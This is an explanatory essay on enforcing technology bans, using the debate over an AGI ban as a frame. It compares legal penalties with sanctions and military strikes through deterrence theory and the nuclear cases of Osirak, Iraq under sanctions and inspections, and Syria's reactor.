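# Enforcing a technology ban by sanctions and military strikes, compared with licensing and legal penalties

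## How a ban on a technology can be enforced

A technology ban forbids some or all actors to build or hold a given technology. Governments enforce such bans in two broad ways. In legal enforcement, a state applies its own law to firms and people by granting or refusing licences, sending inspectors, levying fines and bringing criminal cases. In coercive enforcement, a state uses or threatens economic sanctions, sabotage or military force against another state. Most of the experience with coercion comes from nuclear non-proliferation, the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. More recently, people worried about artificial intelligence have asked which kind of enforcement could hold back superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all important abilities.

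In a September 2025 exchange on the web forum LessWrong, the corporate lawyer Katalina Hernandez argued that AI companies would work around the wording of a ban. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (Hernandez, 2025) objected to proposals that define AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human mental work) as whatever might lead to human extinction, because such a rule could be applied only after extinction, when nobody would be left to enforce it. Hernandez also expected the penalty to be a fine, as under the European Union's AI Act, and compared the likely result with corporate tax avoidance, where by her rough guess multinationals get away with about 80 percent of what the law meant to stop. She proposed that lawmakers ban precisely defined precursors, such as a system's ability to copy itself unaided, and make companies liable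 without proof of intent.

A commenter shared the worry and doubted that better drafting would fix it. The commenter replied that governments often enforce the ban on fissile material by "crippling economic sanctions or by military strikes on enrichment facilities", and that clever lawyers seldom decide the outcome. On this account, the nuclear ban works because of a bottleneck, a scarce input needed to make the banned thing. Many university engineering departments could design a crude bomb, but getting the uranium or plutonium unnoticed is much harder. Another comment on the post warned against relying on lists of forbidden features. The American ban on assault weapons named models and characteristics, and in the commenter's view it ended up regulating mostly how rifles looked, while more powerful hunting guns stayed legal.

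The nuclear ban operates mostly through paperwork, and "sanctions and strikes" describes only a small part of it. The commenter who used that phrase claimed no expertise in non-proliferation.

### The nuclear regime in outline

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. Five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must negotiate disarmament in good faith. Every other member promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and keeps a right to civil nuclear power. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and a member may leave on three months' notice. The ban therefore binds only states that consent to it, and any state accused of breaking it can readily complain that it treats members unequally.

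Treaty members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check nuclear material. Inspectors gear their work to a "significant quantity", roughly enough material for a state to make one bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Hernandez cites these figures as an example of the clear limit an AI ban needs. They are a weaker precedent than she suggests, because they are detection goals for inspectors, not legal limits on possession. Japan lawfully owns tonnes of separated plutonium under safeguards. The treaty forbids making a weapon, so an enforcer still has to argue about what a state intends.

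A state can make the material for a nuclear bomb in two ways. The first is to enrich uranium, nowadays mostly in fast-spinning centrifuges. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and bombs use around 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce both, and well over half of the separation work for a bomb is done by the time the uranium is fit for a power reactor. The second way is to use a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which chemists then separate from the spent fuel. Reactors are hard to hide because they are large and give off heat, but centrifuges fit into halls that a state can bury, as Iran did with one of the enrichment plants that American aircraft bombed in 2025.

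If inspectors find a breach, the IAEA's governing board can report the state to the UN Security Council. The Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, and it can authorise force. Either step needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members, the same five states that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. If the accused state has an ally among the five, the Council is likely to act late or not act. In several cases, single states or small coalitions have acted without the Council's approval.

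The UN Charter restricts the use of military strikes to enforce a ban. Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against other states, except when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". On the usual reading, neither exception covers a preventive strike, which targets a capability that is not yet an imminent threat. States have launched such strikes anyway, though the rule has sometimes affected what they chose to do. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) recall that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, State Department lawyers did not think the Soviet missiles amounted to an armed attack, and held that force would need the approval of the Organization of American States. Chayes and Chayes think this advice contributed to President Kennedy's choice of a naval quarantine over an air strike, but did not decide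 it. Abram Chayes was the department's legal adviser at the time, so he was well informed but had a personal stake in the account.

### Deterrence, compellence, punishment and denial

The vocabulary for threats between states comes largely from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote *Arms and Influence* (1966). Deterrence is a threat meant to prevent an act, such as starting a weapons programme. Compellence is a threat meant to make a state stop or undo something it has already begun, for example by dismantling running centrifuges. Compellence is usually harder because the target has to give way in public, and because the coercer has often already begun to inflict pain and must promise to end it.

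Schelling also separated coercion from brute force. Coercion works only if the target chooses to comply, whereas an air force can destroy a reactor whatever its owner decides. At about the same time, the strategist Glenn Snyder distinguished threats of punishment from threats of denial. Punishment makes disobedience painful, as an oil embargo does, while denial makes the forbidden project fail or take longer, as when suppliers refuse to sell centrifuge parts. A single air raid can destroy one plant by force, delay the whole programme, and threaten punishment if the owner builds another plant. Much of the disagreement over whether strikes "work" comes from people judging the same raid by different effects.

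### When a threat deters

A credible threat is one whose target expects the enforcer to carry it out if the target disobeys. The economics of crime gives a simple way to say how credible it has to be. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated the offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and size of the penalty. Let G be the gain from violating a ban and L the loss that punishment brings. Let p be the chance that punishment falls on a violator, and q the chance that it falls on someone who complied. A violator can expect G − pL. A complier can expect −qL, which is zero only if obedience guarantees safety. Complying is the better choice when

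(p − q) × L > G.

Polinsky and Shavell's survey for an economics dictionary, *Law, public enforcement of* (2008), covers courts that make mistakes and credits the economist Ivan Png with the point that both kinds of mistake weaken deterrence. Acquitting the guilty lowers the chance that a violator is punished (p), and convicting the innocent raises the chance that someone who obeys is punished (q), so both reduce the advantage of obeying. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) observe that standard theory treats the two errors as equally harmful to deterrence, even though most people consider one morally much worse than the other.

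Suppose a violation is worth 10 to the violator, punishment means a loss of 40, and the chance of punishing a violator (p) is 0.3. If compliers are never punished, the expected loss from violating is 0.3 × 40 = 12, which exceeds 10, so the threat deters. If compliers instead face a 0.1 chance (q) of the same punishment, violating adds only (0.3 − 0.1) × 40 = 8 to the expected loss, and a rational target violates. With these numbers, the threat stops working once q exceeds 0.05. When q is 0.1, the enforcer could restore deterrence by raising the loss above 50 or p above 0.35, but if q equals p, no punishment is large enough.

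The chance p is the product of three others: that the enforcer detects the violation, that it then decides to act, and that the action succeeds. If those chances are 0.8, 0.75 and 0.5, p is 0.3. Certain detection would raise p only to 0.375, because the enforcer might still decide not to act, or act and fail. Defense Priorities, a Washington research group, illustrates these two doubts with stock replies to a man holding a gun, "You don't have the guts" and "you can't shoot straight."

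Becker's summary of his theory similarly divides enforcement into discovering the offence, catching the offender and securing a conviction. Domestic law and coercion differ mostly in the middle step. Prosecutors bring cases as a routine part of their job, and defendants can rarely retaliate. A government must make a new political decision each time it considers bombing a reactor or cutting off a trading partner. The target knows this, and knows that acting would do the government some harm.

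Legal enforcement is limited by the size of the penalty, L. The EU's AI Act caps fines for prohibited practices at 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a large firm with a 0.3 chance of paying the full amount, the expected cost is about 2 percent of a year's turnover, and a company that believes it is close to building AGI will value success at far more. Hernandez calls such a fine a "cost of doing business". Polinsky and Shavell generally recommend raising fines until they exhaust the offender's wealth, and adding prison only after that, where the harm avoided justifies the expense. Their survey also supports Hernandez's demand for rules about precursors. A state can punish a chemical company for a leak or for keeping a substandard tank, and punishing it for the tank makes sense when the harm from a leak would exceed anything the company could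 pay. This reasoning applies most strongly to extinction, which no company could pay for.

### The assurance dilemma

The term q matters little inside a tolerable court system, but between hostile states it can decide the outcome. The political scientist Reid Pauly has built a theory of coercion on it. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his book on the subject, starts from how often powerful states fail. American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on who counts, and stronger states in general have achieved their compellent aims in only 36 percent of cases. (These rates probably understate the power of threats somewhat, because they leave out governments that give up a project before anyone threatens them.) Pauly thinks threats often fail for lack of assurance, the target's confidence that it will escape punishment if it obeys. The usual explanation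 is that the threats were not believed or did not hurt enough.

Steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the assurance less believable. A coercer that masses bombers, passes sanctions laws and recruits allies looks more likely to act, but also more likely to attack whatever the target does. It may also have handed the decision to a legislature or an ally with its own aims. In the example above, suppose these steps raise p from 0.3 to 0.4 and q from 0.1 to 0.25. The threat is then more credible, but the target's expected loss from disobeying rather than obeying falls from 8 to 6.

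Pauly gives three reasons why targets expect to be punished whether or not they comply. The coercer may have several demands backed by the same punishment, so meeting one does not spare the target. There may be several coercers, and a deal with one does not bind the others. A confession may also reveal things the coercer did not know and prompt another threat.

In the 1970s and 1980s, Western governments wanted South Africa to give up its secret nuclear programme and to end apartheid. Pauly reads the regime's internal documents as showing that its leaders expected no sanctions relief for nuclear concessions, because apartheid would keep the sanctions in place. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues until Congress passed a comprehensive anti-apartheid sanctions law. South Africa built nuclear bombs and later dismantled them. Pauly argues that it dismantled them to keep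 them from a Black-majority government, so outside pressure deserves little credit for that decision.

He proposes a remedy for each source of fear: the coercer can tie each demand to its own punishment, show control over allies and legislators who might spoil a deal, and tell the target how much it has already found out. He counts at least twenty-one occasions when states threatened sanctions or force to uphold the non-proliferation regime, and examines four closely. Four cases, chosen partly because their documents are available, cannot show how much assurance matters in general, but they make it hard to argue that more pressure always works.

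The inequality also leaves out several factors. The enforcer chooses whether to punish, and the target's likely retaliation weighs heavily in that choice, so p is not fixed. A state with missiles aimed at a neighbour's capital can lower p without hiding anything. The target is also made up of people with different interests. The leader who enjoys the prestige of a bomb may not be among those who go hungry under an embargo, and may gain at home by defying foreigners. G can change too. A government that wants nuclear weapons because it fears attack will want them more after someone threatens to attack it, so a threat can raise the gain from violating along with the cost. Finally, other governments watch how a coercer treats those who gave in, which can affect whether they give in later.

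Another omission is the effect of penalties on how far a violator goes. Polinsky and Shavell use the term marginal deterrence for making penalties rise with the harm, so that a kidnapper still has a reason not to kill. If a state expects the same bombing for a modest enrichment plant as for a weapon, the threat gives it no reason to stop at the plant.

### Managing breaches or punishing them

Chayes and Chayes, both lawyers with government experience, disputed the assumption behind all of this, that states usually break rules because they benefit from doing so. They argued that treaties bind states because governments negotiate them to fit their interests, bureaucracies follow standing rules by habit, and officials feel obliged to obey. They considered wilful violation rare and attributed most breaches to ambiguous language, a government's inability to do what it promised, and the time that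 large social or economic changes take. For instance, a state that signs a treaty to cut sulphur emissions has to build a working system of domestic regulation before its power stations and cars emit less. They recommended clarifying the rule, helping with money and expertise, and making conduct more visible. They judged sanctions to be costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

Chayes and Chayes's account of ambiguity both supports and complicates Hernandez's argument. States exploit ambiguous rules, as companies do. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences allowed certain radars only on the periphery of a country. The Soviet Union put some about 400 kilometres inside its border, where their legality was debatable, and when the United States did not react, it built another at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest frontier. The Americans put covers over missile silos despite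 a promise not to conceal them. But Chayes and Chayes did not think more precise drafting would end this behaviour. Precise rules create their own loopholes, as in the American tax code, and somebody then has to keep revising and interpreting them. An AI ban written around fixed thresholds would need a body to do this from the start.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly keep their treaties but rejected the conclusion that enforcement is unnecessary. In their analogy, a school board member counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them in the district that cut rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in that district had switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states may comply without enforcement because they sign treaties that require little. The need for enforcement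 depends on an agreement's depth, which is the difference between what it requires and what its members would have done without it. Members gain more by cheating on a deeper agreement, so heavier punishment is needed to prevent it.

In a model of a tariff agreement between two states that would otherwise each charge 100 percent, two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the trade record also fits the pattern that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. The old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade approved retaliation only once. When governments agreed on much deeper commitments in the 1990s, they made approval automatic unless every member objected.

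Downs and colleagues' best case of plain cheating is the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian counterpart each exceeded their announced size by a fifth, which neither vague treaty language nor lack of capacity can explain. The United States missed most of Japan's violations. When officials did know of or suspect violations, domestic politics held them back from responding, so better inspection alone would have changed little. The arms agreements that ended the Cold War are evidence against the theory, because they cut arsenals deeply without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing anyway, so the cuts may have been shallower than they look. That is plausible, but similar reasoning could explain away almost any counterexample.

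On technology bans, the two schools disagree less than they seem to, because the same treaty can demand a lot of one member and little of another. Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had no serious wish for a bomb, and for them enforcement has consisted almost entirely of inspections, technical help and patient argument over the reporting rules. The treaty asked a great deal of the few governments that badly wanted a bomb, and they account for most of the cases in which anyone has resorted to embargoes or air strikes.

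## Iraq and Syria: strikes on reactors, and sanctions with inspectors

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1970, accepted IAEA inspections, and still worked towards a bomb. Between 1981 and 2003, other governments tried to stop it with an air raid, a war, an embargo, inspectors with broad rights of access, and finally an invasion. The evidence of what Iraq's leaders thought is unusually good because Saddam Hussein taped many of his meetings and the invading forces captured the tapes. In most cases of coercion, outsiders can only guess whether the target's leaders believed the threat.

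### Osirak, 1981

Iraq first asked France for a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor, a type that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor and a smaller second reactor. That year Saddam, then vice-president, called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". The two reactors, known together as Osirak, were built at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad.

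Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) describes the reactor's serious drawbacks as a source of bomb material. Reactors cooled with ordinary water have few spare neutrons to turn uranium-238 into plutonium. To make much plutonium, Iraq would have had to load extra uranium into the core and surround it with a blanket of uranium. Estimates of how fast the reactor could have produced plutonium differ by a factor of 25, and the highest comes from Jeremy Tamsett, an analyst who defends the raid. The last column below shows how long it would take at each rate to produce 8 kilograms, the IAEA's figure for one bomb, though a very skilled designer could manage with about 5.

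| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to reach 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | about 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists (1979) | about 2 kg | 4 years |
| French officials | about 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israeli officials | about 8 kg | 1 year |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 4 months |

Much of the spread probably comes from different assumptions about the blanket. The CIA thought a blanket could raise output to 10 kilograms a year, but that Iraq would struggle to build one without the IAEA or the French noticing. The US Congressional Research Service estimated that Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to produce enough material for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

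The reactor's fuel was a separate worry because France had promised uranium enriched to 93 percent, which is bomb grade. It delivered about 12 kilograms in 1980, less than half of what the IAEA counts as enough for a uranium bomb. By then French engineers had developed a substitute called Caramel, enriched to only 7 percent. France wanted Iraq to accept it, but Iraq refused. France did not insist on Caramel until after the raid, so it is uncertain which fuel the reactor would have used in the 1980s.

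Iraq would have had to hide any cheating at Osirak from French technicians, who worked there every day and could stay until 1989 under the contract. IAEA inspectors would have come every two to four weeks, and cameras would probably have monitored the reactor pool. According to Reiter, diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods weighing up to 20 kilograms each. It would also have used extra fuel, whose supply France controlled. Sigvard Eklund, then head of the IAEA, said inspectors or French staff would catch any such attempt "with very high probability", as Time magazine reported in *Could Iraq Have Cheated?*.

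Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, disagreed. Iraq had already kept inspectors out for months after an Iranian raid in 1980, on the pretext that the building was unsafe, and it could black out the cameras by pleading wartime conditions. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed on during that closure and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. His reply is persuasive for the years when the French were there, but weaker for the period after 1989, when Iraq could have asked them to leave.

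Israel's leaders were not willing to rely on any of this. Peter Ford's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (2005), which draws on interviews with Israeli policymakers, describes seven years of diplomacy and covert action before the raid. In 1979 Israeli agents blew up the reactor cores at a plant in southern France, and they may have murdered engineers working for Iraq. Israeli leaders doubted that Cold War-style mutual deterrence could work for a country as small as theirs facing a ruler like Saddam. Menachem Begin, the prime minister, was also defence minister, so the cabinet heard less dissent than usual. His government argued that Israel had to act before the reactor started up, because bombing a working reactor would spread fallout over Baghdad. The raid came three weeks before an election, and Ford counts domestic political benefit as one of its two main purposes.

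On 7 June 1981 eight F-16s destroyed the larger reactor in under two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel had made no public threat beforehand, so the raid was at first brute force, in Schelling's sense, rather than coercion. Two days later Begin turned it into a threat by announcing that Israel would let no enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, and that every future Israeli prime minister would do the same. People now call this policy the Begin Doctrine.

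Within two weeks, the UN Security Council condemned Israel's attack in *Resolution 487* (1981) as a clear violation of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. The Council noted that Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, that the IAEA had found them satisfactorily applied, and that Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All fifteen members, including the United States, voted for the resolution, which imposed no penalty on Israel.

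In *Osirak and international security*, the physicist Fainberg thought the raid was premature and set a precedent that damaged safeguards, even if Iraq did want to get a bomb eventually. The raid punished Iraq as a violator at a site where inspectors certified that it was obeying the rules. A government that saw this would expect less protection from compliance and have less reason to build its next plant where inspectors could find it.

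### What the raid did to Iraq's programme

Defenders of the raid say it delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by years. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed as many as 15. Ford estimates at least five to ten, and he thinks later strikes will gain less time because other governments have since buried and dispersed their plants. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making that war easier. Tamsett, who makes the most careful argument on this side, holds that the loss of Osirak pushed Iraq from plutonium to uranium enrichment, where it never overcame problems of supply, science and engineering.

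In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to assess the raid. She agrees that it forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but finds that it also set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. She described the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized", as quoted in a USC Dornsife article written after the 2025 strikes on Iran. In her view, Osirak was meant to teach Iraqi scientists skills they would need if they later got a better reactor outside safeguards.

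Whether Iraq had a weapons programme in 1981 depends on what counts as one. Reiter reports that Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb, citing the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist and defector. Imad Khadduri, another scientist, says the work was civilian until the Israeli bombing, and that anger at the attack made him and his colleagues willing to build a weapon. The Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program* presents his account alongside that of Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who inspected the ruins in 1982 and also judged the earlier programme peaceful. Saddam's own speeches make it hard to fully accept that view. Braut-Hegghammer describes an ambition with little organisation behind it, which fits the evidence better than either extreme.

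Iraq's nuclear programme became better organised after the raid. In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, his best nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned since 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. Saddam told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel and would now build a weapon in secret. Jafar advised against leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because leaving would reveal the plan. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he said. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to scatter their factories, hide heat from reconnaissance, and fit walls that would blow out in an explosion and leave the frame standing.

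Reiter says the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the attack to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. Hamza gave CNN the same figures in 2003, but he described the dollar amounts as total investment, not annual budgets. These figures call for caution because Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who ran the weapons programmes, called Hamza a "professional liar". The former inspector David Albright, who once wrote an article with Hamza, also came to think that Hamza exaggerated his experiences. Other accounts agree that the programme grew a great deal, but not on the exact numbers.

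Progress was slow even with more staff. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), Braut-Hegghammer describes scientists who spent days in meetings blaming one another for delays. In 1985 they promised Saddam a breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be, and by 1987 they knew they would miss the date. Saddam had also banned sensitive purchases abroad, for fear of alerting foreign intelligence. The ban ruled out large-scale centrifuge work, so the scientists fell back on methods such as electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight. Then Kamil took over, ignored the ban, and obtained centrifuge technology from Germany.

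When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had one working centrifuge, equipment to make more, and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for a first bomb by 1993 or 1994. Albright estimated that Iraq would have enough for two bombs by 1995 and be producing enough for three a year by 1997. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if Saddam had stayed out of Kuwait.

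Reiter uses the same history to argue that the raid achieved little. He argues that if Israel had left Osirak alone, inspectors would have kept Iraq from getting the plutonium, and it would have had no bomb by 1991. It had none by 1991 anyway, because its engineers had not yet mastered the explosive lenses, the neutron initiator and several other parts that any bomb needs. This rebuts the claim that the raid kept nuclear weapons out of the Gulf War, but it does not show that Iraq would have followed the rules without the raid. Reiter concedes that inspections at Osirak might eventually have pushed Saddam into a secret programme too, but claims that the raid probably made that programme start sooner.

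Events after the invasion of Kuwait give some support to the Israeli view of Saddam. Kamil ordered a crash effort to make one bomb within six months, using highly enriched fuel from research reactors that the IAEA was supposed to be guarding. Iraq was prepared to break safeguards openly once it felt desperate. The raid probably removed a real but modest danger at a declared site and hastened a larger one at sites that nobody was watching. Israeli intelligence first heard of the secret enrichment work only in 1989. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later led the IAEA, compared the agency in those years to "a beat cop with a blindfold". It routinely inspected the declared reactors until November 1990 and found no sign of diversion (London Review of Books, 1991), which was accurate for those reactors.

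### Inspectors, oil money and bombs, 1991 to 2003

American bombing in the 1991 Gulf War wrecked the nuclear plants that the coalition knew about, and inspectors then found the others. Security Council Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms, required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA handled nuclear disarmament, and a new body, UNSCOM, handled the rest. Because Iraq had lost the war, it could not refuse inspectors access as an ordinary treaty member might. The embargo that the Council had imposed after Iraq invaded Kuwait would stay in place until the Council was satisfied that Iraq had complied.

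Iraqi staff showed the first IAEA team where they had hidden reactor fuel in the countryside during the bombing, and helped to verify it, according to the agency's bulletin (IAEA, 1992). In a lecture at Oxford, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) recounted how senior scientists urged Kamil to declare everything, since they could not hide programmes with thousands of employees. But he ordered them to declare only what foreigners already knew.

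The cover-up failed almost at once. Inspectors led by the American David Kay photographed a convoy of 85 trucks leaving a base with equipment useful only in a nuclear weapons programme. In September 1991 Iraqi guards held a team in a car park to stop it leaving with documents about bomb design. Confronted with evidence, Iraq admitted to a planned centrifuge plant at Al-Furat and a weapons laboratory at Al-Atheer. It let the inspectors blow up the eight Al-Atheer buildings rather than explain their purpose. By early 1994 the IAEA had shipped the last of the highly enriched fuel out of Iraq.

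Meanwhile, Saddam had secretly given up most of the weapons on his own. In 1991 Iraq had declared 48 operational missiles but hidden another 85, along with all of its biological weapons, according to a table by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). In March 1992 it told UNSCOM that it had destroyed the hidden missiles and chemical weapons the previous summer. This was broadly true, but Iraq had also destroyed many of the records that could have proved it.

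The embargo kept Iraq from restarting its nuclear program. Before the war, Iraq had imported 70 percent of its food, medicine and farm chemicals, and paid for nearly all of these imports with oil revenue. The Council froze Iraq's foreign assets and banned its oil exports. Under the Oil-for-Food Programme, which began operating in late 1996, Iraq could sell oil again, but buyers paid into a UN account, and a committee of Council members vetted what Iraq bought with the money. This was denial in Snyder's sense, because a government that doesn't control its main income, and whose purchases outsiders check, cannot easily build a centrifuge plant.

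The American sanctions scholars George Lopez and David Cortright defended this system after the invasion in *Containing Iraq* (2004). They argued that sanctions had pushed Saddam into accepting inspections and monitoring, denied him most of his oil revenue, stopped him from rebuilding his army, and blocked imports needed to make weapons. On their account, Washington went to war against a threat that the UN had already contained. The evidence found in Iraq supports their central point, since there was no programme, but it supports them less well on how long containment could have lasted.

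That evidence came mostly from the Iraq Survey Group, the team that the United States and its allies sent to look for the weapons after the invasion. It found no stockpiles and no serious attempt to restart the nuclear programme after 1991. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to preserve the ability to rebuild once sanctions ended, although it found no written plan for doing so. The Oil-for-Food programme had rescued Iraq's economy from collapse, and Saddam learned to corrupt the programme with kickbacks and surcharges. The survey group estimated his illicit income from 1990 to 2003, including smuggling, at nearly $11 billion. It judged that by the end of 1999 the embargo was close to ending in practice. In May 2002 the Council tried to repair the system by narrowing the controls to a list of goods with possible military uses, but the war began less than a year later, too soon to judge the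 result.

Sanctions hurt ordinary Iraqis most, though the best-known measure of the harm was wrong. In 1995 two researchers with a UN food agency mission suggested in *The Lancet* that sanctions had caused the deaths of 567,000 children. One of them withdrew the finding two years later, after a follow-up visit did not reproduce it. A 1999 UNICEF survey, carried out with the Iraqi government, appeared to show that child mortality had more than doubled in most of the country, and UNICEF spoke of half a million extra deaths. Surveys after Saddam's fall found no such rise. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli reviewed the evidence in *BMJ Global Health* in 2017 and concluded that Saddam's government had manipulated the 1999 data. The embargo still impoverished the country for twelve years while its rulers lived well. The false figures helped to weaken foreign support for sanctions.

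Bombing added little to what sanctions and inspections achieved. In January 1993 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at the Zaafaraniyah plant, which the Gulf War had left largely intact, and curtailed what remained of the work on electromagnetic separation. The larger operation was Desert Fox, four days of American and British strikes in December 1998, after Iraq had stopped cooperating with inspectors. Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, finds that the operation apparently hit just one nuclear-related site, a plant with machine tools suited to centrifuges. The inspectors had left the day before the strikes, and Saddam did not let them back for nearly four years, so the enforcers lost their only good source of information about Iraq.

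### Why disarmament did not end the sanctions

Iraq had essentially disarmed by 1992, but the embargo lasted until 2003. The chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors* draws on the captured tapes to explain this as an assurance dilemma. At a meeting in August 1991, Saddam complained that he had given the Americans everything, the missiles and the chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and had got "not even a piece of bread" in exchange.

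Resolution 687 gave Saddam grounds for the complaint, since no degree of compliance would lift the sanctions automatically. The Council had to agree, and the United States and Britain each had a veto. France and Russia wanted to ease the embargo step by step as Iraq complied, but the Americans and British insisted on complete disarmament first. Saddam tried making a concession in November 1993, when he accepted permanent monitoring of his factories. When that brought no relief, he moved troops towards Kuwait in October 1994, hoping to trade their withdrawal for an end to the embargo. The Americans held the coalition together, and he backed down.

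In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues that Iraq's continued denials prevented sanctions relief, but that each new disclosure also made relief less likely because it proved the regime had lied. The events of August 1995 come close to a test of her argument. Kamil fled to Jordan and told UN inspectors about a biological weapons programme that had filled missile warheads, and about the crash nuclear effort of 1990. Saddam could no longer protect those secrets, so he released them. His agents packed boxes of documents into a henhouse on Kamil's farm and hinted to inspectors that they should look there.

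The CIA concluded in 2004 that this had been a real attempt to come clean while saving face, and that major concealment ended that year. At the time, Western analysts concluded the opposite, because the documents showed that Iraq had fooled the inspectors for four years and so was probably still fooling them. UNSCOM began a new investigation of how Iraq hid things and asked to see military sites and presidential palaces. Saddam's circle took this as proof that the inspections were a cover for overthrowing him.

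In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, confirmed the suspicion when she said that the United States did not accept that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. That October the IAEA reported no sign that Iraq could still produce material for a bomb, but the sanctions stayed in place. A year later Congress made Saddam's removal official American policy. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and chose the second. He expected to be bombed for it, so doubts about American resolve do not explain his defiance.

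Some of the trouble came from inside Iraq. Braut-Hegghammer found that ministers pleaded with their own staff for hours to cooperate and were ignored. Officials hid centrifuge designs in their gardens, some hoping to sell them and others waiting for a new regime. Senior officials did not believe Saddam when he told them the weapons were gone. A rival explanation, popular after the war, is that Saddam bluffed to frighten Iran. *Sanctions with Inspectors* reports no new evidence for this in the tapes, where the conversations are mostly about how to get the embargo lifted.

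The assurance argument doesn't explain, as the chapter admits, why Saddam let inspectors return in November 2002, when he had less reason than ever to think that obedience would save him. The ordinary account works better here, since he gave way as a large army was gathering on his border. The concession came too late to matter. President Bush had told a group of senators in March that he was taking Saddam out, and a year later he said privately that American troops would go in even if Saddam left the country. Historians still disagree about whether the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons or mainly wanted to extend American power. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) distinguishes these two schools. If the second is right, no disclosure by Iraq could have been enough to prevent the invasion.

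American intelligence agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, citing aluminium tubes that they took for centrifuge parts. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that the tubes were probably meant for rockets, that documents describing a uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries, and that three months of inspections had found no plausible sign of a revived programme. He was right, but the invasion began less than two weeks later. The war killed about 4,500 American soldiers and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. Kay, who led the search for weapons afterwards, told Congress that nearly everyone had been wrong. In 1991 the same agencies had been surprised by how much Iraq was hiding, which seems to have led them to discount every later report that there was nothing to find.

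### Syria, 2007

Syria secretly built a reactor with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert near Deir ez-Zor. The design resembled North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon, a graphite-moderated type that France had declined to sell Iraq. Israel learned of the reactor only when construction was well advanced, and asked the United States to bomb it.

President Bush declined to bomb the reactor. In his memoir, which Fuhrmann quotes, he wrote that the mission would be easy militarily but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or stated justification would create "severe blowback". American intelligence agencies were sure that the building was a reactor but much less sure that it belonged to a weapons programme, because nobody had found a plant to separate the plutonium. That doubt made a strike hard to justify to the public after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Israel destroyed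 the reactor on its own in September 2007, before it began operating. Few governments condemned the raid. Syria bulldozed the wreckage, put up a new building on the site, and never rebuilt the reactor.

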